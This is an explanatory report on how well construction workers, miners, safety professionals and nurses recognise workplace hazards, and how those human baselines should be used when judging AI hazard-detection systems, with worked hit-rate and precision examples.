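# Setting human baselines for machine hazard perception in physical workplaces

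## What is hazard recognition, and why compare machines with people at it?

Hazard recognition is noticing a hazard in a workplace and understanding that it could cause harm. A hazard is a condition or action that could injure people or make them ill if nobody controls it. Recognition comes before every other safety measure because people cannot guard against a danger they have not noticed. Tests show that construction workers and miners miss many hazards. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) cites official figures showing that 1,034 workers died in the US construction industry in 2024 and that 39% of the deaths were from transport and contact incidents, which include being struck by vehicles and mobile equipment.

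Several companies now sell or use software to help recognize hazards. Builders including Skanska, Turner Construction and Balfour Beatty already use AI to keep workers safe, according to the trade publication Construction Dive. Buyers will want to know whether such a system finds hazards as well as people do. The answer depends on what counts as a hazard, which people the system is compared with, and how successes and failures are counted.

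In the example used throughout this section, a labourer is checking levels behind an excavator. The operator has a poor view to the rear, and the excavator begins to reverse.

### What counts as a hazard

The international standard for safety management, ISO 45001, defines a hazard as a "source with a potential to cause injury and ill health". A note to the definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces in its glossary entry *Hazard*, adds hazardous situations and circumstances in which exposure could lead to harm. Pam Pryor thinks definitions this broad are of limited use. Her *Hazard as a Concept* (2024), a chapter of the Australian Institute of Health & Safety (AIHS) handbook for the profession, separates hazards from failures of control and from risk. A moving excavator is a hazard, while a broken reversing alarm or an absent spotter is a failure of control.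 If such failures counted as hazards, the list would be endless. One test that Pryor discusses is whether any risk would remain if the thing were gone. Removing the excavator would make the labourer safe, but mending the alarm would not, because the excavator could still hit him. The test works less well where several hazards interact.

Researchers who build machines often define hazards differently. In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) treat a hazard as any breach of a written safety rule, and they removed clauses containing words such as "except" or "unless" so that annotators and models could apply each rule to a picture. Depending on the definition, the same scene can hold one hazard (the excavator), three (the excavator, the labourer's position and the missing spotter), or none if no rule on the list covers reversing. Comparing a machine's score with a human score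 means little unless both use the same definition.

Many studies of human performance sort hazards by the energy that would do the damage. The idea usually goes back to Gibson in 1961, and Haddon and Wigglesworth elaborated it in 1973. Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020), in *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, use ten energy sources:

| Energy source | Examples on a construction site |
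|---|---|
| Gravity | Work at height, unprotected edges, objects that could trip someone |
| Motion | Moving heavy equipment, transport of materials |
| Mechanical | Rotating shafts, conveyor belts, hand saws |
| Electrical | Overhead power lines, unprotected panels |
| Pressure | Compressed gas cylinders, unstable soil in a trench |
| Temperature | Steam, hot surfaces, flammable substances |
| Chemical | Asbestos, lead paint, fumes |
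| Biological | Mould, insects, snakes, viruses |
| Radiation | Radiation from hot work such as welding, X-rays, low lighting |
| Sound | Equipment noise, pile driving, blasting |

The reversing excavator belongs under motion. Some placements look forced, such as low lighting under radiation, and AIHS points out that the scheme has no category for psychosocial hazards such as bullying or excessive workload and does not work well for harm that appears decades after exposure. It works well enough for physical hazards in a photograph. Sorting hazards this way also shows a weakness in any single average. Of the 115 hazards that Uddin and colleagues analysed, 46 were gravity hazards and only five were radiation hazards, so an overall score from their photographs mostly reflects how well people recognise falls, trips and moving plant.

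### Seeing, recognising, judging, acting

A labourer near a moving excavator must do four things to avoid injury: see the excavator, recognise that it is coming towards him, judge the risk, and step clear or signal the operator to stop. ISO 45001, as worded in ERA's *Occupational health and safety risk / OH&S risk*, defines risk as the likelihood of a hazardous event combined with the severity of the injury. Psychologists divide the sequence in different ways. *Understanding the Sociocognitive Process of Construction Workers' Unsafe Behaviors*, for example, has three stages and combines understanding a hazard and estimating it in the second. Most tests of hazard recognition measure only the first two of the four steps.

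People can fail at each step for different reasons. In *Competencies for the Competent Person*, Hrica and Eiter (2020) describe a framework for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) that treats knowledge of hazards, awareness of the situation, perception of risk and motivation as separate influences. They then interviewed nine health and safety professionals from stone, sand and gravel mining. The interviewees talked about knowledge, awareness, experience and the willingness to stop and fix a problem, but none brought up risk perception. The sample was small, and Hrica and Eiter suggest that the topic was missing because the checklists mines commonly use often contain no risk assessment.

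Machines can also detect the objects in a scene but misjudge whether they pose a hazard. Zhou made two versions of each of 355 construction scenes, with the same worker pasted near an excavator in one and far from it in the other, then asked two small open models whether a struck-by hazard was present. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, confirmed the excavator in 98% of the pictures when asked directly. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could also tell near from far fairly well. It ranked a near picture above a far one 82% of the time, compared with 68% for the model's own answers and 50% for guessing. Yet the model called 74% of the far scenes hazardous. It was worse at spotting the worker (62%), but missing a worker would not explain a false alarm. Most of the failure lay between seeing the objects and recognising whether they posed a hazard, so a better camera would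 not have fixed it.

### Who looks for hazards now

The labourer is the first person who could notice the danger, but he is concentrating on the levels. His crew may have talked through the job that morning and written a job hazard analysis, a list of the hazards they expect from the task. Uddin and colleagues describe two weaknesses in this practice. It assumes that workers can predict conditions that will emerge later in the day, and crews usually prepare their lists alone, so a hazard that another crew creates may not be on any list. A different contractor's excavator is one such hazard. Checklists have a related weakness, in that people tend to look for what is on the list.

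In US mines, eCFR's *Examination of working places* also requires a competent person designated by the operator to examine each working place at least once each shift, before miners begin work there. OSHA's *Competent Person*, which defines the term for construction, requires someone who can identify existing and predictable hazards and has the authority to correct them promptly. An examiner at the start of the shift can find a cracked rock face or a blocked walkway, but may miss hazards that arise later, such as those from an excavator that was still parked during the examination. Safety professionals, who work on health and safety full time, have more training, but some oversee several sites from a corporate office and see each one only occasionally.

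### What the machines do

Object detectors are the older technology. They draw boxes around helmets, people and vehicles in camera images. An engineer then adds a rule that turns the boxes into warnings, such as an alarm when a worker and an excavator come within a set distance of each other. Zhou notes that somebody must design each rule, train each detector on labelled site pictures and calibrate each threshold to the camera's geometry. Such a system can monitor the rear of the excavator all day, but only for the one thing its rule covers.

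Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, could cover far more with less preparation. In *SafeBuild-Bench* (2026), a model must pick the main hazard in a scene from similar-looking alternatives and describe it in its own words. Some scenes contain no hazard. Ng and colleagues give the model a picture and a safety rule and ask whether the scene complies with the rule, violates it or falls outside it.

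Commercial products of this type are mostly advisory. A superintendent using DroneDeploy's *Safety AI* walks the site with a 360-degree camera, uploads the footage and receives a report, typically within minutes, that links each finding to a US safety standard. The company describes the product as an addition to the safety team and leaves the final decision on every finding to people. A manager could learn from such a report that labourers keep working behind the excavator, but it would arrive too late to protect the labourer in the scene.

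Robots that work among people are a different case, because no person checks the machine's judgement before it acts. A driverless excavator would have to see the labourer, recognise the danger and stop, replacing the operator's check to the rear. There is little evidence on this use. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand Construction Workers?* (2026), an exploratory study motivated by human-robot collaboration, had general-purpose models name workers' actions and emotional states in 1,000 still images and found that performance varied substantially between tasks and categories. Still images cannot show whether a robot would stop in time.

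A system's role also depends on how a site uses it. Software sold to advise an examiner becomes a replacement if a manager cancels the examiner's round because the software's report covers the same things.

### Counting hits and misses

To score a person or a machine, researchers need an answer key, meaning the list of hazards that they treat as truly present in each scene. Four outcomes are then possible. Suppose a camera behind the excavator takes 200 photographs in a week, and in 20 of them a worker stands in the machine's path:

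| | Worker in the path | No worker in the path |
|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 16 hits | 14 false alarms |
| System stays silent | 4 misses | 166 correct silences |

Prevalence is the share of photographs that show the hazard, which is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The hit rate is the share of real hazards that the system finds, which is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 16 out of 30, or about 53%.

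Accuracy, the share of all photographs that the system gets right, is 91%, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 90%. A bare percentage in an advertisement is therefore hard to interpret. DroneDeploy advertises 95% "safety risk accuracy" and, in the same description, mentions identifying risks "at 95% confidence", but neither phrase identifies a hit rate or a precision. NYU's *How generative AI could help make construction sites safer* repeats the figure as accuracy and quotes the engineer Chen Feng asking how to fix the remaining 5%. It matters a great deal to the labourer whether that 5% consists of missed hazards or needless alarms.

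Real counts of hazardous and safe scenes can be much more uneven. Zhou also gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 140 unedited photographs, each showing a worker and an excavator. The model flagged 65 of the 70 in which the worker was inside the excavator's operating radius, a hit rate of 93%, but cleared only 8 of the 70 in which the worker was outside it. Precision was therefore 65 out of 127, or 51%, and it was that high partly because the test had equal numbers of hazardous and safe photographs. The source collection held 654 safe photographs. At the same rates, running the model on all of them would produce about 580 false alarms alongside the 65 hits, lowering precision to roughly 10% without changing the hit rate. An observer can always gain hits by raising more alarms, so separating skill from readiness to raise an alarm requires additional measures.

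Tests of people often leave half of the table empty. Uddin and colleagues asked workers to report every hazard they could find in a photograph. Their answers can be scored as hits and misses, but nobody can count all the harmless things in a picture that a worker rightly left out.

### Three uses of a human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a stated task. Its most basic use is to help readers interpret a machine's score. If a model reports the danger from a piece of mobile equipment in four out of five attempts, it helps to know that 27 of the 34 workers who examined a photograph of such a danger for Uddin and colleagues also reported it. Almost any group can serve this purpose if the researchers describe who the people were and what they did.

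Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, audited 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering, mostly on subjects far from workplace safety. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28% gave a human score without the number of participants. The team then tested people and 20 models on the same 960 questions. Thirteen models outscored people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only six outscored people who had read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. On one test the published human score was 99%, while participants in the new experiment reached 61% at best, perhaps because they could not zoom in on small details. Kang and colleagues do not fault the older figure, which was meant only to show that people could solve the task. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological AI evaluations, developers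 should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions of the test. Hazard studies could adopt those items unchanged.

A baseline used to justify removing a human check must meet a much higher standard, because it has to measure the check that would be removed. An examiner on foot can walk round the excavator, ask the operator where it is going next and order it to stop, whereas the 34 workers had only a photograph. A model could beat their score by ten points and still find fewer hazards than the examiner, or it could find more; the workers' score cannot show which. DroneDeploy says that its product catches risks a walkthrough might miss, which is plausible, but its product description gives no count of what a walkthrough finds. Equal scores would not be enough either, because people and models can fail on different items, so a site that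 replaced one check with another that had the same hit rate might catch some new hazards but miss others that it used to catch. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, every model correctly answered at least 32 questions that the majority of unhurried viewers got wrong, and some models missed hundreds that the majority got right.

A human baseline can be too low a target even when researchers have measured it well. Hrica and Eiter report a NIOSH laboratory study in which mine safety professionals correctly identified 61% of the hazards. A machine that matched them would miss about four in ten. That miss rate may be tolerable in a second opinion that a safety manager reads alongside her own notes, but it is not tolerable in an alarm that is a labourer's last protection from a reversing excavator.

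## How many hazards do workers find?

Ordinary workers mostly score below the 61% that mine safety professionals reached in the NIOSH laboratory. Researchers and trainers often say that workers miss about half of the hazards around them, which is a summary of studies that counted quite different things. The oldest of these studies examined documents and tested no workers.

### Sixteen photographs

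The fullest figures by type of hazard come from Uddin and colleagues. They recruited 287 workers, including plumbers, carpenters and electricians, at 57 US workplaces. The workers averaged 13 years' experience in construction. Each looked for hazards in two photographs picked at random from a set of 16, which showed real jobs such as crane lifts, welding and drilling. For an earlier project, 17 safety professionals had used the list of ten energy sources to write an answer key of 120 hazards, with at least five per photograph.

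*Focus on the fatal-four* (Albert, Pandit and Patil, 2020) reproduces the answer key for one photograph, which lists eight hazards: nearby mobile equipment, passing traffic, a pinch point, an uneven surface, a sharp saw blade, concrete dust, hot surfaces and gas-operated equipment. A worker could point to the traffic straight away but would need to know something about the tool to report the hot surfaces.

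Uddin and colleagues left out the mechanical, biological and sound hazards, because the whole set contained only five of them. That left 115 hazards and, across all the workers, 4,106 chances to report one, or about 14 per worker. For each hazard they calculated the share of its viewers who reported it, and then averaged those shares within each energy source:

| Energy source | Hazards in the key | Average hit rate |
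|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 46 | 60.1% |
| Electrical | 9 | 44.5% |
| Temperature | 10 | 42.7% |
| Motion | 27 | 42.6% |
| Pressure | 5 | 15.2% |
| Chemical | 13 | 8.5% |
| Radiation | 5 | 5.5% |

The statistical tests support ranking the first four types above the last three, but they do not establish an order within either group. Some of the averages are also uncertain. The pressure average is based on five hazards, and its confidence interval has an upper limit of 45%. The standard deviation among the ten temperature hazards was 40 percentage points, as workers reported some of them nearly every time and others hardly ever.

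Uddin and colleagues report average hit rates of 47% for the four better-recognised hazard types and under 10% for the other three, giving each type equal weight. Averaging all seven types the same way gives an overall hit rate of 31%. Giving each hazard equal weight instead raises the overall rate for the same answers to about 43%, because many of the hazards are gravity hazards, which workers recognise more often than average.

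The reason workers did so badly on pressure, chemical and radiation hazards is less clear. Uddin and colleagues suggest that national safety campaigns may have taught people to look for falls, moving equipment and electricity. They did not test this, and they note that workers found temperature hazards about as often as motion hazards, even though the campaigns do not stress temperature. The photographs may also have contributed, since a picture does not show ultraviolet light from a welding arc or the smell of a solvent.

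Albert, Pandit and Patil looked at the campaigns more directly. They appear to have used the same 287 workers, 57 sites and 16 photographs, but they sorted the 120 hazards by whether each belonged to one of the four leading causes of death in US construction: falls, being struck by something, being caught in or between things, and electrocution. These four accounted for about 70% of the industry's deaths between 2003 and 2015, and the safety regulator OSHA has built a widely used training programme around them. On average, crews found 57% of the 75 hazards in this group and 18% of the other 45. The best crew found 94% of the 75 hazards and the worst found 29%.

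The grouping follows the training programme, not how deadly each hazard is, so this result doesn't show that workers notice what is most likely to kill them. The leading causes include loose material on the floor that could trip someone, but exclude silica dust and toxic fumes. They also include trench collapse, although Uddin and colleagues class unstable trench soil as a pressure hazard, one of the types that workers reported least. The comparison also can't show that the training worked, because managers at every site confirmed that they offered it, so there was no untrained group. Albert, Pandit and Patil make no causal claim.

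The crew scores also do not show what a team can find by looking at a scene together, because most of the photographs a crew examined would have had only one viewer from that crew. Each crew had about five workers, and each worker examined two random photographs. Over all 120 hazards, the crews' average works out to about 42%, almost the same as the individuals' average.

The difference between obvious and less obvious hazards also appears outside construction. In *Patient safety in the 'Room of Horrors' simulation* (2025), 30 student nurses, 30 novice nurses and 30 experienced nurses looked for 11 hazards that researchers had built into a simulated patient's care. Most noticed food left out despite a nothing-by-mouth order. Many missed that the patient was still receiving a painkiller despite raised liver enzymes, a hazard they could recognise only by connecting the two facts. These hazards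 threaten patients rather than staff, and the sample is small, so the results are weak evidence about hit rates on a building site. They suggest, however, that both experts and beginners can overlook a danger when nothing in the scene looks wrong by itself.

### A mining figure in construction research

Papers on construction safety often cite an Australian mining study for the finding that workers miss up to 57% of hazards. In that study, *Mining workers ability to identify hazards using a picture survey*, Bahn (2013) tested 54 people newly hired by an underground mining contractor in Western Australia. They had finished a one-day safety induction and were due to start work the next day. A third had never worked in mining, and two were office staff. Each looked at six pictures of the contractor's worksites and listed the hazards. On average they named 26 of a possible 60 hazards (43%) and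 missed the other 57%. Scores ranged from 4 to 60, and both extremes came from people new to the industry.

Bahn accepts that the pictures may have contained more than the 60 hazards counted. Bahn and the contractor settled on ten per picture because the contractor considered anyone who could find ten to be competent. Participants also named missing warning signs and too little mesh on the walls as hazards, but these would be failures of control under Pryor's definition. A stricter list would have changed the 43%, though nobody can tell in which direction without rescoring the answers.

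Construction researchers usually credit the 57% to a different article that Bahn published in the same year, *Workplace hazard identification and management*. Its abstract describes two workshops in which teams drawn from 77 employees of an underground mine listed the hazards in their own work areas as obvious, trivial, emerging or hidden. Most teams listed 8 to 12 hazards in each category, while the least experienced team listed no more than five in any. The abstract gives no percentage, and one would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many hazards the teams could have listed. The 57% probably comes from the picture survey, in which 43% of hazards were found and 57% were therefore missed.

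Some later accounts omit or misstate details of the finding. Uddin and colleagues cite it in a passage on construction without mentioning mining, and Albert, Jeelani and Han, in *Developing hazard recognition skill among the next-generation of construction professionals* (2020), offer it as evidence about construction workplaces. Albert, Pandit and Patil write that workers may miss up to 57% of hazards "in realistic work environments", but the workers were looking at six pictures in an induction room. "Up to" is also wrong, because the 57% was an average and the lowest scorer missed 93%. In the trade press, Byrne's *Workers blind to hazards, research shows* reported that five of the 54 could not identify a single hazard, whereas Bahn had written that five found none in at least one of the six pictures.

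The 57% figure could still be a reasonable estimate for construction, and it is close to the share of hazards that workers missed in Uddin and colleagues' study. But it can't separately confirm a construction figure, because new miners, many of whom had never been underground, might score the same as experienced builders for different reasons.

### Plans on paper

A British study often cited alongside this one is even further from a test of what workers notice. In *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, Carter and Smith (2006) examined method statements from three UK projects. A method statement describes how a crew will carry out a task, and usually has a risk assessment attached. Carter and Smith compared the hazards listed in each statement with those it should have listed given current knowledge.

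The statements identified at most 89.9% of the hazards they should have on a nuclear industry project, 72.8% on a railway project, and 66.5% on a project that combined railway work with general construction. No more than 6.7% of the statements identified every hazard they should have. Carter and Smith give all of these figures as maximums, so the typical figures may have been lower.

Bahn nevertheless describes the result as the share of hazards that workers were able to identify, and Uddin and colleagues write that individuals may miss up to 33%, which is roughly 100% minus 66.5%. A planner at a desk has time, colleagues and old documents to copy from, but cannot see the site as it will be on the day. The plan can therefore include hazards that no one on site notices and omit many that the crew would notice. For a company that wants software to check its method statements, the range of 66.5%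 to 89.9% does give some idea of how complete such documents were on three projects about 20 years ago.

Someone also had to judge which hazards each method statement should have contained. In a later study by the same Edinburgh group, *Subjectivity in data extraction* (Smith, Beausang and colleagues, 2008), three people read the same 16 method statements and estimated how likely the hazards were to cause harm. In the worst case, their estimates for a single statement differed by more than 30 percentage points. The estimates concerned likelihood, not which hazards existed, but the disagreement is a reason for caution with any score that depends on one reader's judgement.

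### Where the 45% comes from

The most widely repeated figure is that workers identify about 45% of hazards. In *Energy Based Hazard Recognition*, Harper-Slade (2024) told New Zealand builders that people on sites can identify only "up to 45%". The US contractor Haskell repeats the figure on its web page *Next-Level Safety*, and Ayer (2026) applied it to individuals in general in *Energy-Based Safety*, a conference session description. All three use it to introduce the energy wheel, a diagram of ten energy sources that prompts people to look for hazards they would otherwise forget.

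The figure almost certainly comes from field trials in *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition* (2013), published by the Construction Industry Institute, a research body whose members include large contractors and the companies that hire them. Its team followed 18 crews on six US projects, including a power plant, a pulp mill and a food factory. Before each four-hour work period, the researchers noted which hazards the crew identified and discussed at its pre-task meeting. Two safety managers and a member of the research team then watched the work and recorded the hazards the crew actually encountered. The team divided the first count by the second to get a "hazard recognition index". A crew that discussed nine hazards before a period in which the observers recorded 20 would score 45%.

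The researchers measured each crew over at least six work periods before trying to improve its performance. At baseline, the share of hazards crews recognised ranged from 29%, for a mechanical crew at an oil and gas facility, to 57%, for two crews at the food factory. The simple average is 45%, although the institute says only that crews recognise less than half. In *Empirical measurement and improvement of hazard recognition skill*, Albert, Hallowell and colleagues (2017) later reanalysed field experiments on the same kinds of intervention, covering 103 workers and more than 3,000 hours of observation. They describe workers as typically unable to "identify and manage" over 55% of the hazards in their immediate surroundings, which is in line with the 45% average.

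The team measured how well a meeting anticipated hazards over the next four hours. The baseline gave no credit for hazards that workers noticed later, so a forklift that everyone on a crew saw and avoided still counted as a miss if nobody had mentioned it at the meeting. Hazards that arose only after the meeting also counted as misses.

In one of the trials, six crews on two of the projects received a magnetic board with a symbol for each energy source. They used it at the planning meeting and could add hazards during the work, as long as they did so before anyone was exposed. The crews' average rose from 52% at baseline to 76% at the planning stage with the board, and to 82% when the researchers also counted the later additions.

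Crews therefore did spot new hazards as the work went on, which the 45% figure excludes. But the larger jump came at the meeting, before work had started. Crews must have been able to foresee many of the hazards missing from the earlier meetings, and could name them when they had a reminder in front of them. Unpredictable work therefore can't explain the whole gap, and the gap isn't a failure of eyesight either.

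Harper-Slade divides the 55% of hazards that workers don't mention into two parts: 35% go unmentioned because of limits in how the brain processes what people see, and 20% because work is unpredictable. If that is right, workers identified 45 of every 80 hazards that they had a fair chance of anticipating, or 56%. The article credits its material to the Construction Safety Research Alliance in Colorado but names no paper for the split, so the 56% is only an illustration. Ayer's version leaves out unpredictability and attributes the gap to cognitive biases.

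The 45% from the field and the 43% from the photographs are close, but the two measurements are not fully independent. Albert, Pandit and Patil trace the 16 photographs to the institute's project, and Alex Albert was an author of both the institute's report and the paper by Uddin and colleagues. The two tasks also differ so much that there is no particular reason to expect the averages to match. A worker looking at a photograph has the hazard in front of him, while a crew in a meeting has to imagine it.

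The differences between types of hazard are better supported because, except for temperature, they appear in both the field and photograph tasks. In the field data, Albert, Hallowell and colleagues found the highest baselines for gravity, motion, mechanical and electrical hazards, and the lowest for temperature, chemical, radiation and biological ones. Workers looking at photographs also did badly on chemical and radiation hazards, but they found a fair share of the temperature hazards.

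### What "workers miss half of hazards" can and cannot mean

| Study | People tested | Material | Answer key | Share found | False alarms counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | 287 US construction workers | Two site photographs each, from a set of 16 | 115 hazards from a list by 17 safety professionals | 5% to 60% by type, about 43% overall | No |
| Albert, Pandit and Patil | Apparently the same workers, scored as 57 crews | The same photographs | 120 hazards, listed by the professionals or found by the workers | 57% for the four leading causes of death, 18% for the rest | No |
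| Construction Industry Institute | 18 crews on six US projects | The crews' own upcoming work | Hazards that a three-person panel recorded over four hours | 29% to 57%, average 45% | No |
| Bahn | 54 new hires at an Australian mining contractor | Six pictures of underground worksites | Ten hazards per picture, agreed with the contractor | 43% | No |
| Carter and Smith | None | Method statements from three UK projects | Hazards that the statements should have identified | At most 66.5% to 89.9% | None reported |

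The last column limits what we can conclude from the others. Uddin and colleagues scored only hits, so a worker who called every object in a photograph a hazard would have scored 100%. Albert, Pandit and Patil went further and allowed hazards that workers reported into the answer key, so an unusual answer could lengthen the list instead of counting as an error. Conversely, a worker who sees a cable on the floor but thinks it too obvious to mention scores the same as one who never saw it. All of these percentages therefore reflect both workers' ability to recognise hazards and their willingness to report them.

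Within those limits, one version of the claim holds up well. When researchers ask US construction workers to list the hazards in a photograph, or listen to them plan a job, the workers name fewer than half of the hazards that safety professionals list. Site managers have good reason to worry about this, particularly for chemical and radiation hazards, which crews are unlikely to mention unprompted.

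None of these studies measured what workers noticed at the moment of exposure, so the claim does not mean that people on a site fail to notice half of the dangers they come close to. A person who forgot to mention a moving excavator in the morning may still hear it coming in the afternoon. Reporting also varied by hazard, so the claim does not mean that any given hazard has an even chance of going unnoticed. Most viewers reported the mobile equipment in one photograph, while only about one in 18 mentioned the average radiation hazard. Because every item in an answer key counts the same, a hit rate of 45% could mean that workers missed mostly trip hazards or mostly lethal ones.

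The mix of hazards is what is most likely to mislead anyone comparing a machine with people. Researchers have since given AI models the same 16 photographs, which makes the workers' 43% an obvious score to beat. A system that reported all 46 gravity hazards in the 115-item key and nothing else would score 40%, nearly matching the workers. If it also reported the 27 motion hazards, it would score 63%, 20 points above the workers, while missing every electrical, temperature, pressure, chemical and radiation hazard in the set.

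## Do experience and safety training make people better at finding hazards?

Experience and safety training probably both help people find hazards, but the gains in tests are modest, and having a job in safety seems to help more than years in the trade. There is also less evidence than the number of papers suggests, because three of them describe the same 49 people.

### Searching a mine on a screen

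*Recognizing Mine Site Hazards* (Eiter, Bellanca and colleagues, 2018) describes the NIOSH experiment that produced the 61% hit rate for mine safety professionals. The researchers wanted the task to be closer to a real workplace examination than a set of close-up photographs, so each participant stood inside a circular screen about 10 metres across and 3 metres high and searched life-size panoramas of a surface stone mine. The 32 panoramas included eight each from the pit, the plant, the roadways and the workshop. Twenty-four contained between two and seven hazards, 101 in total, and the other eight contained none. The team staged 58 of the hazards at a real limestone mine and created or accentuated the other 43 with photo-editing software.

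Participants had up to two minutes for each panorama and pressed a button whenever they spotted a hazard, while eye-tracking glasses recorded their gaze. A press counted as a hit if the person's gaze had just settled on or very near a hazard, or did so within the next second. The researchers also checked every press. Participants did not have to name the hazard to score a hit, so a press in the right place for the wrong reason would still have counted.

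Safety professionals needed at least two years in an environmental, health or safety job. Experienced miners had more than two years in jobs such as labourer, equipment operator or foreman, and new miners had less than two.

| Group | People | Average years in mining | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety professionals | 12 | 20.3 | 61% |
| Experienced miners | 11 | 13.8 | 56% |
| New miners | 12 | 0.6 | 50% |
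| Students | 14 | 0.7 | 47% |

The average professional therefore found about 62 of the 101 hazards and the average student about 47. The best individual score was 78%, below the 90% used as the threshold for mastery in earlier mining research.

Only the difference between professionals and students was statistically significant. The four averages fall in the order expected if experience helped, but the groups were so small that chance could explain the five-point difference between professionals and experienced miners or the six-point difference between experienced and new miners. The experiment was also too small to rule out real differences in these comparisons. When Eiter and colleagues analysed the results by type of hazard instead of by location, no difference between groups was significant.

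The test may also have suited the professionals. The seven hazards in one workshop panorama included a blocked fire extinguisher, a driver without a seatbelt and a worker without safety glasses. Pryor would call these failures of control, and workplace inspectors are used to looking for them. Former mine inspectors and safety professionals had also helped to choose the hazards. Part of the professionals' lead may reflect a greater readiness to press the button. The eight hazard-free panoramas could have shown whether they raised more false alarms, but Eiter and colleagues report only hits.

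Hit rates varied more by type of hazard than by type of person. They averaged below 50% for fire and electrical hazards and around 80% for machinery, hand tools and hoisting. Eiter and colleagues suggest that people are best at finding the hazards that injure miners most often, because trainers concentrate on those. Their accident figures do not fit this explanation well, since hoisting accounted for only 17 of about 17,000 accidents between 2009 and 2015. The test also included just five hazards from the three best-recognised types.

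Familiarity with the place may also matter. People found 56% of the hazards in the cluttered workshop and only 48% on the roadways, although the team had expected them to do worst in the workshop. Mine operators were not used to examining roads as workplaces, but the road scenes also contained more fire and electrical hazards, which may account for some of the difference. Clutter may still make hazards harder to find when they are close together. NIOSH researchers found that mineworkers searching the panoramas tended to miss clustered hazards, where two or more fell within the central field of view.

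### Attitudes to risk

*Identify the Influence of Risk Attitude, Work Experience, and Safety Training* (Eiter and Bellanca, 2020) measured the same 49 people's attitudes to risk, using a general questionnaire and three mining scenarios. In one scenario, a worker climbs onto a conveyor belt to fetch a dropped wrench without first locking out the belt, and participants said how comfortable they would be doing the same. People who were less comfortable with the scenarios found more hazards, although the correlation was weak (0.28). In a statistical model, people who answered the general questionnaire more cautiously also had higher hit rates, but this effect disappeared among safety professionals.

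Eiter and Bellanca infer that enough safety training and experience can overcome a person's own bias about risk. This conclusion is tentative because the study had only 12 professionals, and cautious people may simply press the button more often. In their model, a professional's odds of finding a hazard are nine times a student's, but that estimate seems to apply to people with a risk score of zero, which is outside the scale's range. The averages, 61% for professionals and 47% for students, give an odds ratio of about 1.8.

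### Years in the trade and work in safety

*Hazard recognition and risk perception in construction* (Perlman, Sacks and Barak, 2014) separates these two kinds of experience better. In the study, 61 people were asked to identify the hazards in a typical building project. Those who toured a virtual site found more hazards than those who worked from photographs and construction documents. As Eiter and Bellanca recount, safety directors outperformed both civil engineering students and superintendents, who run sites from day to day and had worked for about as many years as the directors. The researchers had expected the superintendents to do best.

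According to Eiter and colleagues, Perlman and colleagues attributed the directors' success to experience and formal safety training. The training part of that explanation is hard to reconcile with Perlman and colleagues' finding that skill at identifying hazards had no apparent correlation with hours of safety training or with work experience. The directors may have done better because they look for hazards every working day, or because people who are good at it choose safety careers. The mine study cannot settle the matter, because its safety professionals had also worked in mining an average of six and a half years longer than its experienced miners.

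Other comparisons suggest that time in a trade is not enough to make people good at finding hazards. Eiter and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzeng, Lin and Fang in which experienced construction workers were no more accurate than inexperienced ones. In *Hazard Recognition and Risk Perception Skills among Union Electricians* (2020), apprentices and journeymen, who have completed their apprenticeship, looked at photographs of the leading hazards in their trade. Both groups found fewer hazards than experts thought acceptable, and the journeymen's judgements of risk also fell short of the experts' expectations.

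The first year in a job may be an exception. Haas, Eiter and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience on Worker Health*, regrouped the 49 participants in the mine study by time in their current position:

| Time in current job | People (approximate) | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 23 | 49% |
| 1–5 years | 15 | 58% |
| 6–10 years | 4 | 59% |
| 11–20 years | 4 | 65% |
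| Over 20 years | 3 | 56% |

The only reliable difference is between people in their first year and everyone else, and even that is hard to interpret because the first-year group probably included many of the students. Haas and colleagues suggest that hit rates might fall after 20 years of experience because of poorer eyesight or a move from doing the job to teaching it. But the fall is based on only three people, so it may not need an explanation.

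Newcomers may make up for some of the hazards they miss by being careful. Haas and colleagues also surveyed 2,683 mineworkers and found that those in their first year in the industry reported following safety rules most closely. However, the workers were describing their own behaviour, and nobody checked their answers.

*The Role of Work Experience on Hazard Identification*, by Aroke, Esmaeili and colleagues, provides the best evidence that years in construction help. Its 45 participants searched 35 images of building sites for up to 20 seconds each, and the analysis covered falls from ladders. Years of experience correlated strongly with the share of hazards found (0.65). But the participants with no experience were university students taking safety classes, while the others were construction workers. A large gap between students and workers could produce that correlation even if a worker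 with 20 years' experience did no better than one with five. A company that wants to compare a machine with the strongest human performance would therefore do better to start with its safety staff than with its longest-serving tradespeople.

### The same question in a hospital

*Patient safety in the 'Room of Horrors' simulation* tested nurses at three levels of experience. Each had ten minutes alone with a simulated patient's room and medical records. Experienced nurses found an average of 4.5 of the 11 hazards (41%), novices 3.4 (31%) and students 3.1 (28%). After adjustment for age, gender and earlier training, experienced nurses still found significantly more hazards, both obvious ones and those that required them to connect two facts. Novices and students did not differ significantly.

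The "experienced" nurses had between one and five years in nursing, with an average of just over three, while the novices averaged four months. As in the mine study, the improvement appeared after the first year, but the result doesn't cover veterans because no one in the experienced group had more than five years in nursing. The effect of years in the trade also can't be separated from the effect of safety work, because every nurse's job includes watching for harm to patients. The experienced nurses still missed more than half of the hazards.

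### What training adds

The novice nurses' results also suggest that courses may help only a little. Ninety per cent of the novices had received some patient safety education, compared with 57% of the students, but they found barely more hazards. This evidence is weak because the researchers recorded only whether people had received such education, and the novices might have done worse without it.

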